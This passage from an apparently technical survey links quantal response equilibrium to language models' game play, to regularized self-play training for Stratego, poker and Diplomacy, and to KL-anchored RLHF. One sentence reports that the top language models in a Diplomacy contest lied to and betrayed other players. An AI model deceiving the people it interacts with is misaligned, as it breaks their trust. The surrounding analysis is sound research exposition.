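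The result for people holds up better. Each game has at least 4,800 pairs of choices, enough for the advantage to outweigh the same penalty, though choices within a group aren't independent. A version of correlated QRE with one slack for the whole game gives a fairer comparison because it has the same number of parameters as logit QRE. Its average divergence is lower, 0.0072 compared with 0.0093, but it fits better in only six games, worse in five and equally well in one.

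Zhao and colleagues constructed the last row by multiplying people's choice frequencies by the models' frequencies, not by observing people play against models, so the two sides' choices are independent by design. This favors logit QRE, which assumes independence, and its advantage here is little evidence of how people and models would play together. A baseline with a constant rate for each side would fit these data perfectly with two parameters.

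The same baseline exposes a problem in the row for models against models. Because the prompts contained no shared signal, the two choices should be close to independent. If they are, two constant rates would have an average divergence of at most about 0.0025 with 200 pairs, roughly a hundredth of the divergence of either equilibrium model. So although correlated QRE fits slightly better than logit QRE, both fit poorly.

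### Larger games

Zhao and colleagues also had the language models play seven games with three, five or seven actions each. In two of these games, the reported divergences for logit QRE can't be right. At λ = 0, logit QRE predicts uniform play, whose divergence from any data is at most the logarithm of the number of outcomes. This limit is 2.2 for nine outcomes and 3.2 for 25, but the reported best fits are 10.6 and 7.4. The program that fitted logit QRE must have missed better solutions.

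In the other five games, correlated QRE fitted better for 75 of the 105 pairings of models, logit QRE fitted better for 18, and the other 12 were too close to call. In three of these games correlated QRE fitted better for every pairing, by margins well above the Akaike penalty for its extra slacks. In another, logit QRE fitted better for 16 of the 21 pairings. Correlated QRE also fitted better in all 56 comparisons in a three-player game, but there the prompts showed each model only its own payoffs. The models had no information to predict how the others would play, so logit QRE's assumption of correct beliefs was especially implausible. Noisy introspection and level-k do not make that assumption, so a comparison with either would show whether correlation adds anything, but the paper compares only equilibrium models.

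### Language models when deletion leaves one action

Rationalizability has its best chance against noise models in dominance-solvable games, where iterated deletion leaves each player one action. In the simplest example, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, only defection survives if each player's objective is their own payoff. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's version, so rationalizability has a hit rate of 5%. Subtracting the half of the actions it allows gives a score of −0.45. Selfish logit choice can't fit that cooperation rate either, so the assumed objective is probably wrong.

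The reasoning model o1 cooperated 16% of the time, which gives rationalizability a score of 0.34. Logit choice with a suitable λ and rationalizability with a 16% error rate both fit this rate exactly, but they predict different responses to a change in payoffs. If the payoff lost by cooperating doubled, logit choice with the same λ would predict that cooperation falls to 3.5%, while a constant error rate would predict no change.

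A test of beliefs about others requires at least two rounds of deletion. Ann and Bob's game works well even though it leaves each player with two actions. Rationalizability deletes Ann's z whether its payoff against Bob's r is 4 or 400. Suppose instead that Ann reasons in two noisy steps at λ = 1. In the first step, Bob responds to uniform beliefs about Ann and plays r about 5% of the time. In the second, Ann plays z about 7% of the time when the payoff is 4, and almost always when it is 400. An experimenter could have a language model play Ann in both versions, with new payoffs and neutral labels to reduce the chance that it has seen the game before. A third version could replace Bob with a program that never plays r, to rule out the possibility that the model is simply drawn to the large number.

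A noise model's fit is less informative when a game has one obvious outcome. In one of the three-action games, pairs drawn from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini chose the only pure-strategy equilibrium 98–99% of the time. Logit QRE fitted these pairs better than correlated QRE because its prediction approaches certainty as λ rises. But so few errors provide little evidence about which mistakes are more likely.

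### A rejection test in matching pennies

Rationalizability rules out no behavior in asymmetric matching pennies, because each action is a best response to some belief. Regular QRE is easier to reject because of its monotonicity axiom. Suppose that at k = 8 a model plays Top 95% of the time as Row, but Left less than 12.5% of the time as Column, which makes Bottom the better action. This play is inconsistent with every regular QRE in which Row has correct beliefs about that Column play, whatever the value of λ or the shape of the response function.

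In this test, the analyst first checks that Top's share is reliably above one half, then that Left's share is reliably below 1/k. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemini 3.8 Flash played Top 98.9% of the time at k = 8 and never played Left in 360 replies as Column. Replies to the same prompt tend to agree, so treating each of the 36 prompt versions as one observation is safer. If each version independently had a 12.5% chance of producing Left, the chance of seeing none would be 0.875³⁶, or 0.8%, so Gemini fails the test even on this cautious count.

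| | Left share needed for Top to be better | Models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 25% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| k = 8 | 12.5% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 |

Haiku's failure at k = 4 is the least certain, since it played Left 19.4% of the time. The other models pass, but passing shows only that their play is consistent with some regular QRE.

One step of reasoning from uniform beliefs explains why a model would choose Top. If Left and Right are equally likely, Top's advantage is k/2 − 1, which is 0 at k = 2, 1 at k = 4 and 3 at k = 8. Qwen's reasoning supports this explanation. Foster read six replies that Qwen gave as Row, and in five of them Qwen compared its two actions by treating Left and Right as equally likely.

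The logit part of the explanation fits less well, as GPT-6 Luna's separate fits suggested. It predicts far fewer errors at k = 8 than at k = 4, but five of the six models made about as many or more. Luna chose Bottom in 8 of 360 replies at k = 4 and in 9 of 360 at k = 8. The best single λ for both games is 2.3, which predicts 34 errors at k = 4 and fewer than one at k = 8. A constant error rate of 2.4%, also a one-parameter model, has a log-likelihood 35 higher. The exception is Gemini, whose share of Top rose from 64% to 99%. For the other five, a best response to uniform beliefs with a small fixed error rate describes play as Row better than one logit step does. It doesn't describe their play as Column, where uniform beliefs make both actions equally good, yet every model except Nemotron clearly favoured Right.

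The rejection also depends on whom the models thought they were playing. Foster's prompts described the opponent only as "another participant", so a model had no reason to expect the opponent to play Column as it would itself. In Holt and Goeree's experiment, people chose Left 16% of the time. Against opponents who choose Left at that rate, Top is the better action at k = 8, and Gemini's choices as Row would be consistent with regular QRE. Repeating the experiment with prompts that identify the opponent as a copy of the same model at the same settings would test more directly whether the models' beliefs are correct.

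## Training agents for Stratego and poker with regularized equilibria

Analysts fit noise models to choices that players have already made, but designers of game-playing programs add noise on purpose during training. In a zero-sum game with hidden information, a program that learns by playing against itself may cycle among strategies without settling on one, and a reward for randomness can prevent this.

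### Why plain self-play cycles

In one zero-sum version of matching pennies, Column pays Row $2 if both coins show heads and $1 if both show tails, and Row pays Column $1 if the coins differ. If Row shows heads with probability p and Column with probability q, showing heads rather than tails earns Row an extra 5q − 2 dollars on average and Column an extra 2 − 5p dollars. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads 40% of the time, and Row wins an average of 20 cents a game.

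Suppose p and q both start at 50%, and each player keeps shifting probability towards whichever action is currently better. Heads is better for Row, so p rises, and tails is better for Column, so q falls. Once q is below 40%, tails becomes better for Row and p starts to fall. When p drops below 40%, Column shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats because each player's shifts keep changing which action is better for the other.

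A standard learning rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × its expected payoff) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The step size η sets how fast the player learns. With η = 0.25, Row's probability of heads swings more and more widely, rising to 56%, falling to 19% and then climbing to 76%.

For some learning rules, the average strategy over the whole run approaches equilibrium even though the current strategy does not. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving poker, relies on this. But averaging is awkward with neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) points out that an exact average requires storing every past network, and that approximations introduce errors.

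### A reward for randomness

The alternative is to change the game so that the current strategy converges. Each player receives the usual payoff plus α times the entropy of their own strategy. A player who maximizes this sum follows the logit rule with λ = 1/α, so the Nash equilibrium of the modified game is a logit QRE of the original. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) states this equivalence for networks of players. Subtracting the opponent's entropy bonus from each player's payoff keeps the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives, and the modified game then has exactly one equilibrium.

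At α = 1, Row shows heads 48.9% of the time in this equilibrium and Column 39.1%. The equilibrium is stable, but Row can be exploited. If Column always shows tails, Row's average winnings fall from 20 cents to about 2 cents.

Some learning rules reach a QRE without an explicit bonus. In Q-learning, a player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. A player that explores by softmax chooses actions by applying the logit rule to these estimates. The estimates stop changing only when they equal the actions' expected payoffs against the opponents' current play, and the players are then at a QRE. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved that a smooth form of Q-learning always converges to a QRE in two-player zero-sum games and in networks of such games, as long as every player's exploration rate is positive. The rates can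 differ between players.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general training method called magnetic mirror descent. It has a reference policy ρ, which they call the magnet. At each step, the player computes every action's expected payoff Uₜ(a) against the opponent's current play and switches to the policy π that maximizes

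Σ π(a) Uₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ), where KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The first term rewards payoff. The second penalizes distance from the reference, and with a uniform reference it amounts to an entropy bonus. The third penalizes distance from the current policy πₜ, which keeps each step small. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η Uₜ(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

With two actions, this is simpler in log-odds:

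new log-odds = (1 − w) × old log-odds + w × (reference log-odds + payoff advantage/α), with w = αη/(1 + αη).

With a uniform reference, the last bracket is the logit response, so the player moves only a fraction w of the way towards it.

In the example, α = 1 and η = 0.25 give w = 0.2.

1. Both players start at 50%, so their log-odds of heads are 0. Heads is better by 0.5 for Row and worse by 0.5 for Column. The new log-odds are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Row and −0.1 for Column, which means probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%.
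2. Row's advantage from heads is now 5 × 0.475 − 2 = 0.375, so Row's log-odds become 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.155, or 53.9%. Column's disadvantage has grown to 0.625, which takes Column to 44.9%.

The table compares this with the plain rule at the same step size. Each cell gives Row's probability of heads, then Column's.

| Step | Plain self-play | Magnetic mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
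| 1 | 53%, 47% | 52%, 48% |
| 2 | 55%, 43% | 54%, 45% |
| 3 | 56%, 38% | 54%, 42% |
| 15 | 19%, 45% | 48%, 39% |
| 26 | 76%, 33% | 49%, 39% |

To find where the method stops, set πₜ₊₁ and πₜ both equal to π. Raising both sides to the power 1 + αη and cancelling one factor of π leaves π(a)^(αη) ∝ ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η U(a)), and therefore

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp(U(a)/α).

The fixed point does not depend on the step size. It is the reference policy with each action reweighted by its payoff. When the reference is uniform, this is the logit rule with λ = 1/α.

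Sokota and colleagues proved that the players converge to this point exponentially fast if η is at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff. In the example, that limit is 0.25, and each step is guaranteed to shrink a measure of the distance to the QRE by at least a fifth. A smaller α brings the QRE closer to Nash equilibrium but also requires smaller steps, and at α = 0 there is no guarantee. For games with several moves, the proof requires strategies for the whole game to be written in a special form. Researchers use a different version with neural networks, which updates each decision separately. This version converged in tests on small games, but without a proof of convergence.

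### Moving the reference

With a fixed reference, the players remain at a QRE however long they train. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method Perolat and colleagues used for the board game Stratego, removes this bias by repeating three steps.

1. **Penalize.** The program subtracts α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from a player's reward for taking action a, and adds the opponent's corresponding penalty so that the game stays zero-sum.
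2. **Converge.** The players learn in this modified game until they reach its equilibrium, π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp(U(a)/α).
3. **Move the reference.** That equilibrium becomes the new ρ, and the process starts again.

In the coin game with α = 1 and a uniform first reference, round one ends at the QRE of 49% and 39%. The equilibria of the next three rounds are 43% and 35%, then 39% and 37%, then 38% and 39%. By the eighth round, both players are within half a percentage point of the Nash probability of 40%.

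The process can stop only when a round's equilibrium equals the reference it started from. The factor exp(U(a)/α) must then be the same for every action the player uses, so those actions all earn the same payoff, as a mixed Nash equilibrium requires. The penalty is also zero, because the policy equals its reference. A moving reference preserves what was learned in earlier rounds, whereas a fixed uniform reference always pulls players back towards 50–50.

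The method can start from a poor reference. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method on ordinary matching pennies with α = 0.2 and a first reference in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. After one round, the players show heads 90% and 26% of the time, and after two more, 48% and 50%. In games like this with a single Nash equilibrium, the results of successive rounds are known to converge to it. A larger α makes each round faster and more stable but leaves its result closer to the old reference, so the method needs more rounds.

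### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for the search methods that had worked in poker, where a Texas hold'em player can be dealt only 1,326 different two-card hands. DeepNash, built by Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, did not use search. It trained a neural network with R-NaD, updating the reference policy after a fixed number of learning steps and gradually blending each penalty into the next.

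A network that uses the logit formula to turn scores into probabilities gives every legal move some chance of being played. Perolat and colleagues found that the resulting rare mistakes slightly distorted DeepNash's play, so they removed the least likely moves, first during the last part of training and again when the program played.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon and placed third in its rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. DeepMind presented these results as expert human level. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an ε-equilibrium, but finding a best response in Stratego is intractable, so they relied on match results instead of measuring ε.

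Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, disputed how strong those opponents were. Most serious players had left Gravon by 2022, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, losing most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

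### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a rival system, Ataraxos, the first to play Stratego at a superhuman level. It also learns from self-play without human games, but it keeps the reference fixed and reduces α. For moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the penalty weight α in training round n is 0.05/n^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate falls too, so the program takes large steps while the penalty is strong and small ones when it is weak.

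The program stayed weak when the penalty fell too slowly. When the penalty fell too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also searches during play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from many sampled predictions. It uses the estimated payoffs to take one more step of magnetic mirror descent, for the current decision only, and samples its move from the updated policy. Search raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty for straying from the trained network, the rating fell to 1733, lower than without search, because the search exploited quirks specific to its own simulated opponent. Removing the pull towards the random reference lowered the rating only to 2174.

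In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer was paid extra for wins and draws, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the former world champion Vincent de Boer, who had helped to develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

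Sokota and colleagues trained their program for less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at 2025 prices. DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs have never played each other.

The match tested exploitability better than DeepNash's anonymous games did, because a strong opponent was trying to find weaknesses. But a person has far less opportunity to find them in 20 games than the trained attackers had against the Go program KataGo. The code for Ataraxos is public, so researchers could train an attacker against it in the same way.

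With a fixed α and reference, magnetic mirror descent provably converges to a QRE, but the exploitability of that QRE stays above zero. *NashDreamer* (2026), which compares magnetic mirror descent with R-NaD for training game-playing agents, notes that the method has no known convergence proof when the designer lowers α or replaces the reference during training. Ataraxos's success therefore depends on a schedule that works in practice but has no such proof.

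### Poker and similar games

In small poker games, a computer can store a separate strategy for every situation and calculate exploitability exactly. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues compared magnetic mirror descent with CFR in this setting, using both a falling α and a moving reference. In each situation, CFR adds up how much more each action would have earned than the strategy in use, and shifts probability towards actions with positive totals. Magnetic mirror descent was competitive with the original CFR, but an improved version of CFR, called CFR+, did best. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier method from the group behind R-NaD had taken 200,000.

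Larger games require neural networks, and many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely, would fail in them. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this belief on five games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. None is poker, but all have hidden information and between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations. The games are liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on a 3 × 3 board, in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses a turn.

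The researchers compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs:

- Three were general policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and PPG is a variant of it.
- ESCHER adapts CFR to neural networks.
- NFSP and PSRO build on a collection of past strategies. NFSP repeatedly trains a best response to the average of its earlier strategies, and PSRO trains one to an equilibrium mixture of them.
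- R-NaD was the seventh.

The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, while ESCHER and PSRO mostly did much worse. The table gives some figures, on a scale where 1 means losing every game to the best possible opponent.

| | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
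| Magnetic mirror descent, neural network | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
| PSRO, 10th percentile of 50 settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Discounted CFR, no neural network | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

The values in the first row come from a trained attacker, so the true values may be higher, but the gap to PSRO is large. Adapting CFR to neural networks failed, but the last row shows that CFR itself is still far better when the whole strategy fits in memory.

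Earlier studies probably found PPO so weak because their entropy bonus was too small. Average results were best with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01, so researchers who kept the default were running something close to plain self-play.

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that the policy-gradient methods would do well and tuned the competing methods themselves, so they published every run and their tuning procedure. They consider the question open because four of the five games are similar to each other, dozens of newer variants of NFSP and PSRO remain untested, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving when training stopped at 10 million steps.

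Later work supports them in a much larger game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. However, these wins against people do not establish an upper limit on what a trained attacker could achieve.

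### What α says about the agent

A fitted λ is meant to describe a player, but the designer chooses α to make learning converge. In the R-NaD example with the coin game, α was 1 in every round. After the first round, an analyst would correctly estimate λ = 1 from the players' choices. After many rounds, both players show heads 40% of the time, which is a logit QRE only if λ is infinite.

Ataraxos's designers fixed a schedule in advance that raised 1/α from 20 to about 500. α would have followed the same path if the network had learned nothing, so the 25-fold increase doesn't mean the program became 25 times as rational. DeepNash's designers treated the leftover randomness as a defect and filtered it out.

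Trained agents' limits come from the size of the network, the amount of training and the situations that self-play rarely reaches. KataGo blundered against its attackers in such rarely reached situations, and no penalty weight would have predicted those blunders. If an agent has reached a QRE through training with a fixed α and a uniform reference, fitting λ to its choices would only recover 1/α, which the designer already knew.

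## Anchoring agents to human play in Diplomacy and language-model training

DeepNash and Ataraxos could learn without human games because, in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game against any opponent. Games in which players gain by cooperating can have many equilibria, and a strategy from one may do badly against a player who follows another. A program that works with people must therefore learn which equilibrium they use. One method replaces the uniform reference policy with an anchor policy, a model trained to imitate human play. Language-model training often uses the same formula, with the base model as the anchor.

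### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

Suppose two allies must each choose, without talking, to meet in the north or the south. Each gets 1 if both go north, 1.2 if both go south and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting in either place is a Nash equilibrium. Two copies of a program that train against each other, starting from 50–50 play, will settle on the south, which initially earns 0.6 on average against 0.5 for the north. But if 90% of people go north out of habit, a program that goes south with a human partner earns 0.12 on average, while going north would earn 0.9. More self-play doesn't help, because the copies never meet anyone with that habit.

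The board game Diplomacy has this problem on a large scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. All players give their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so players usually need allies to make progress. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and must infer each other's intentions from moves. If nobody wins, a common scoring rule divides one point in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. The average score is 1/7, or 14.3%.

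*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than average against six of the human-trained agents. DORA had found an equilibrium that was far from human conventions.

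### The anchored response

An anchored player maximizes expected payoff minus α times the KL divergence from the anchor policy ρ. The solution is the formula that magnetic mirror descent reaches with a fixed reference:

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp(U(a)/α).

A very large α gives pure imitation, and a very small one gives a best response among the actions the anchor allows.

If the anchor goes north 90% of the time in the meeting game, two allies who both use the anchored response at α = 1 go north 96% of the time. At α = 0.1, even two programs that start from 50–50 play end up in the north. At α = 0.01 they go south again, because the south's initial advantage of 0.1, divided by α, adds 10 to its log-odds, while the anchor adds only log 9 = 2.2 to the north's. From a 50–50 start, the programs settle on the anchor's preferred direction only if α is above about 0.046.

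The Diplomacy papers use λ for this penalty weight, which is the inverse of precision, so λ = 0 means exact maximization and a large λ means imitation. The values below use α instead.

Anchoring also affects how an analyst should interpret an agent's choices. Suppose the anchor picks the worse of two actions 90% of the time, and that action's payoff is 0.1 lower. At α = 0.1, the anchored player still picks it 77% of the time. In a regular QRE, a player can't choose the worse action more often than the better one, and a logit fit would give λ = 0. An analyst who knows the anchor's probabilities can recover the correct value of 1/α. The log-odds of the worse action fell from 2.2 to 1.2, and dividing that drop by the payoff gap of 0.1 gives 1/α = 10.

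### piKL

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned the anchored response into a search method called piKL, which their program uses on each turn of no-press Diplomacy.

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The same network serves as the anchor.
2. Every player samples a set of orders from their current policy.
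3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates what each alternative would have earned against the other players' sampled orders. The program updates Q(a), the average payoff of each alternative so far.
4. Each player's policy becomes π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + α log ρ(a)) / (κ + α)], where κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, this is the anchored response to Q.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program draws its orders from its average policy.

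Jacob and colleagues tested how well the program predicted human orders in 226 games left out of training, and how it scored against six copies of the imitation network. At α = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. At α = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

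A little anchoring therefore improved play, at least among programs that resemble people. But the gain over unanchored search was small and could be due to chance. In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL at α = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the best unanchored program averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

### A distribution of penalty weights

People differ in how closely they follow convention and how carefully they calculate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the single α with a distribution, much as heterogeneous QRE does with λ. In each round of the search, every player draws an α and responds as a player of that type would. In games, the program usually draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, for itself and the others. It then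 chooses its actual orders at α = 0.0001, because the other players can't know which type it is. This makes its play close to a best response to a varied human population.

The mixture produces serious blunders more often than a single α that produces small mistakes at the same rate. Suppose the anchor rates two actions equally and one of them scores 0.1 less. The four types together choose the worse action 6.7% of the time, and so does a single type with α = 0.038. If the difference is 0.3 instead, the mixture still chooses the worse action 1.2% of the time, but the single type chooses it only 0.04% of the time.

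Bakhtin and colleagues also used this search during self-play, with the human anchor fixed throughout. They had found that without the penalty, even a program that started from a human-trained network drifted away from human play as training continued. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. "High" drew α from 0.01 and 0.1, and "Low" drew it from 0.0001 and 0.1.

Both versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. BRBot, one of the comparison programs, had learned a best response to the imitation network.

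| | Average score | Rank by Elo, of 43 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 2 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 50 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 50 |

The ranking covers participants with at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but the results don't establish that they were better than the strongest people or than BRBot. In games among programs, the Diplodocus versions scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%, a much wider gap. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had learned to exploit blunders that the imitation network makes more often than people do.

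Diplodocus could still make unconventional moves despite being anchored to human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls a game in which it entered one of Austria's home centres early, a move that players often regard as an act of war. He thought Diplodocus had raised the standard of no-press play.

### Cicero and its successors

Cicero added negotiation in natural language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how an anchored planner chooses Cicero's moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes its messages. The anchor for each player depends on the conversation as well as the board, so if France promises to support England, the anchor can give that order a higher probability. The planner combines these probabilities with estimated payoffs to predict everyone's orders, then chooses Cicero's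 orders and plausible orders for the player it is talking to. The language model writes a message consistent with this plan, and Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. This result reflects the performance of the whole system and does not show how much anchoring contributed. Experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the next moves when the system linked messages to plans, compared with 83% when the language model saw only the game state and the conversation.

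Later work moved the planning into language models. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL to generate training data and then fine-tuned a language model to reproduce the anchored response. A player may have 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, so the model chooses orders one unit at a time. Xu and colleagues proved that multiplying the targets for each unit gives the original formula. DipLLM beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with an estimated 1.5% as much training data, though this comparison leaves out negotiation, which Cicero was built for.

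General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training, using software that Duffy, Paech and colleagues present in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They found that larger models tended to play better. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the most successful models in an earlier contest lied to and betrayed other players, whereas Cicero generally did not lie about its own plans. Cicero was anchored to human play so that it would cooperate well with people, and contests among models don't show how well the models would do that.

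Anchoring has also spread to other tasks. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses it to train stand-ins for human players of the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies it to simulated driving, but reverses the divergence to KL(ρ, π). In a single choice with no other terms in the objective, this changes the solution to

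π(a) = α ρ(a) / (c − U(a)),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a bad action then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the loss, instead of exponentially, so an agent trained this way keeps more of people's costly habits.

### The same formula in language-model training

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward r(y) to each reply y, assuming that the raters choose by the logit rule with r as the payoff and λ = 1. Second, the developers train the language model to maximize its average reward minus α times its KL divergence from the base (or reference) model, which is the language model as it was before this training.

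If Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(r(y)/α) over all replies, and π\*(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/α)/Z, the training objective can be rewritten as

Σ π(y) r(y) − α KL(π, base) = α log Z − α KL(π, π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π\*. The best possible policy is therefore the anchored response, with the base model as anchor and the reward as payoff. The table applies the formula to a prompt with three possible replies.

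| | Reward | Base model | α = 5 | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 50% | 43% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Reply B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 29% | 1% |
| Reply C | 2 | 20% | 26% | 53% | 99% |

In this limited sense, a fine-tuned language model is a logit responder around its base model. Comparing the two models' log-odds gives the difference in reward divided by α, but not the reward and α separately. Lowering the sampling temperature differs from lowering α because it also sharpens the base model's distribution. At α = 1, halving the temperature raises C to 70%, but halving α raises it to 80%.

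### Where the comparison breaks down

Training does not reach the exact solution because it stops after a limited number of steps and the network cannot adjust each reply's probability separately. Developers may also train a model in several stages with different rewards and references, in which case no single α describes the finished model.

The reward is also an estimate of what raters like, which may have little to do with the payoffs in a game. A model that plays matching pennies was probably never rewarded in proportion to the prizes in the prompt. A λ fitted to its choices therefore doesn't measure the 1/α used in its training, even if that training converged perfectly.

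Finally, the formula applies to whole replies, but the model chooses one token at a time. Suppose two openings are equally likely under the base model. The first leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second always leads to 2.5. At α = 1, the trained model picks the first opening 70% of the time, even though its average reward under the base model is only 2, because the trained model would usually continue it with the better reply. The value of an opening is α times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/α) over its continuations under the base model, and Xu and colleagues use a similar formula to split up Diplomacy orders. When a model reasons before choosing an action, the log-odds of its final answer therefore need not follow the payoff gap.

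### Nash learning from human feedback

A single reward per reply also can't represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the comparison itself the payoff. Two copies of the model answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the reply that raters prefer. Both pay a penalty for leaving the base model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the game's unique solution as a QRE. More precisely, it is an anchored one:

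π(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(P(y beats π)/α),

where P(y beats π) is the probability that a rater prefers y to a reply drawn from π.

Without the penalty, the equilibrium of the cyclic example gives each reply a third of the time. If the base model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the penalized solution at α = 0.1 is about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. Raters would prefer a model that always answers C over this one in 59% of comparisons, so the trained model is exploitable in the original game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, treat this as an unavoidable bias of regularized methods. They proved that a different learning rule converges to an equilibrium without the penalty if some equilibrium gives every reply a positive probability. However, a model trained without the penalty loses the protection the anchor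 gives when estimated preferences are wrong.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the method by training a model against policies chosen to expose what it has learned poorly, since a model learns little if it meets only familiar opponents. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the regularized game to diffusion models, which generate images. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* replaces simultaneous choices with sequential ones, partly because the Nash solution must randomize whenever no reply beats all the others.

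### The consensus game

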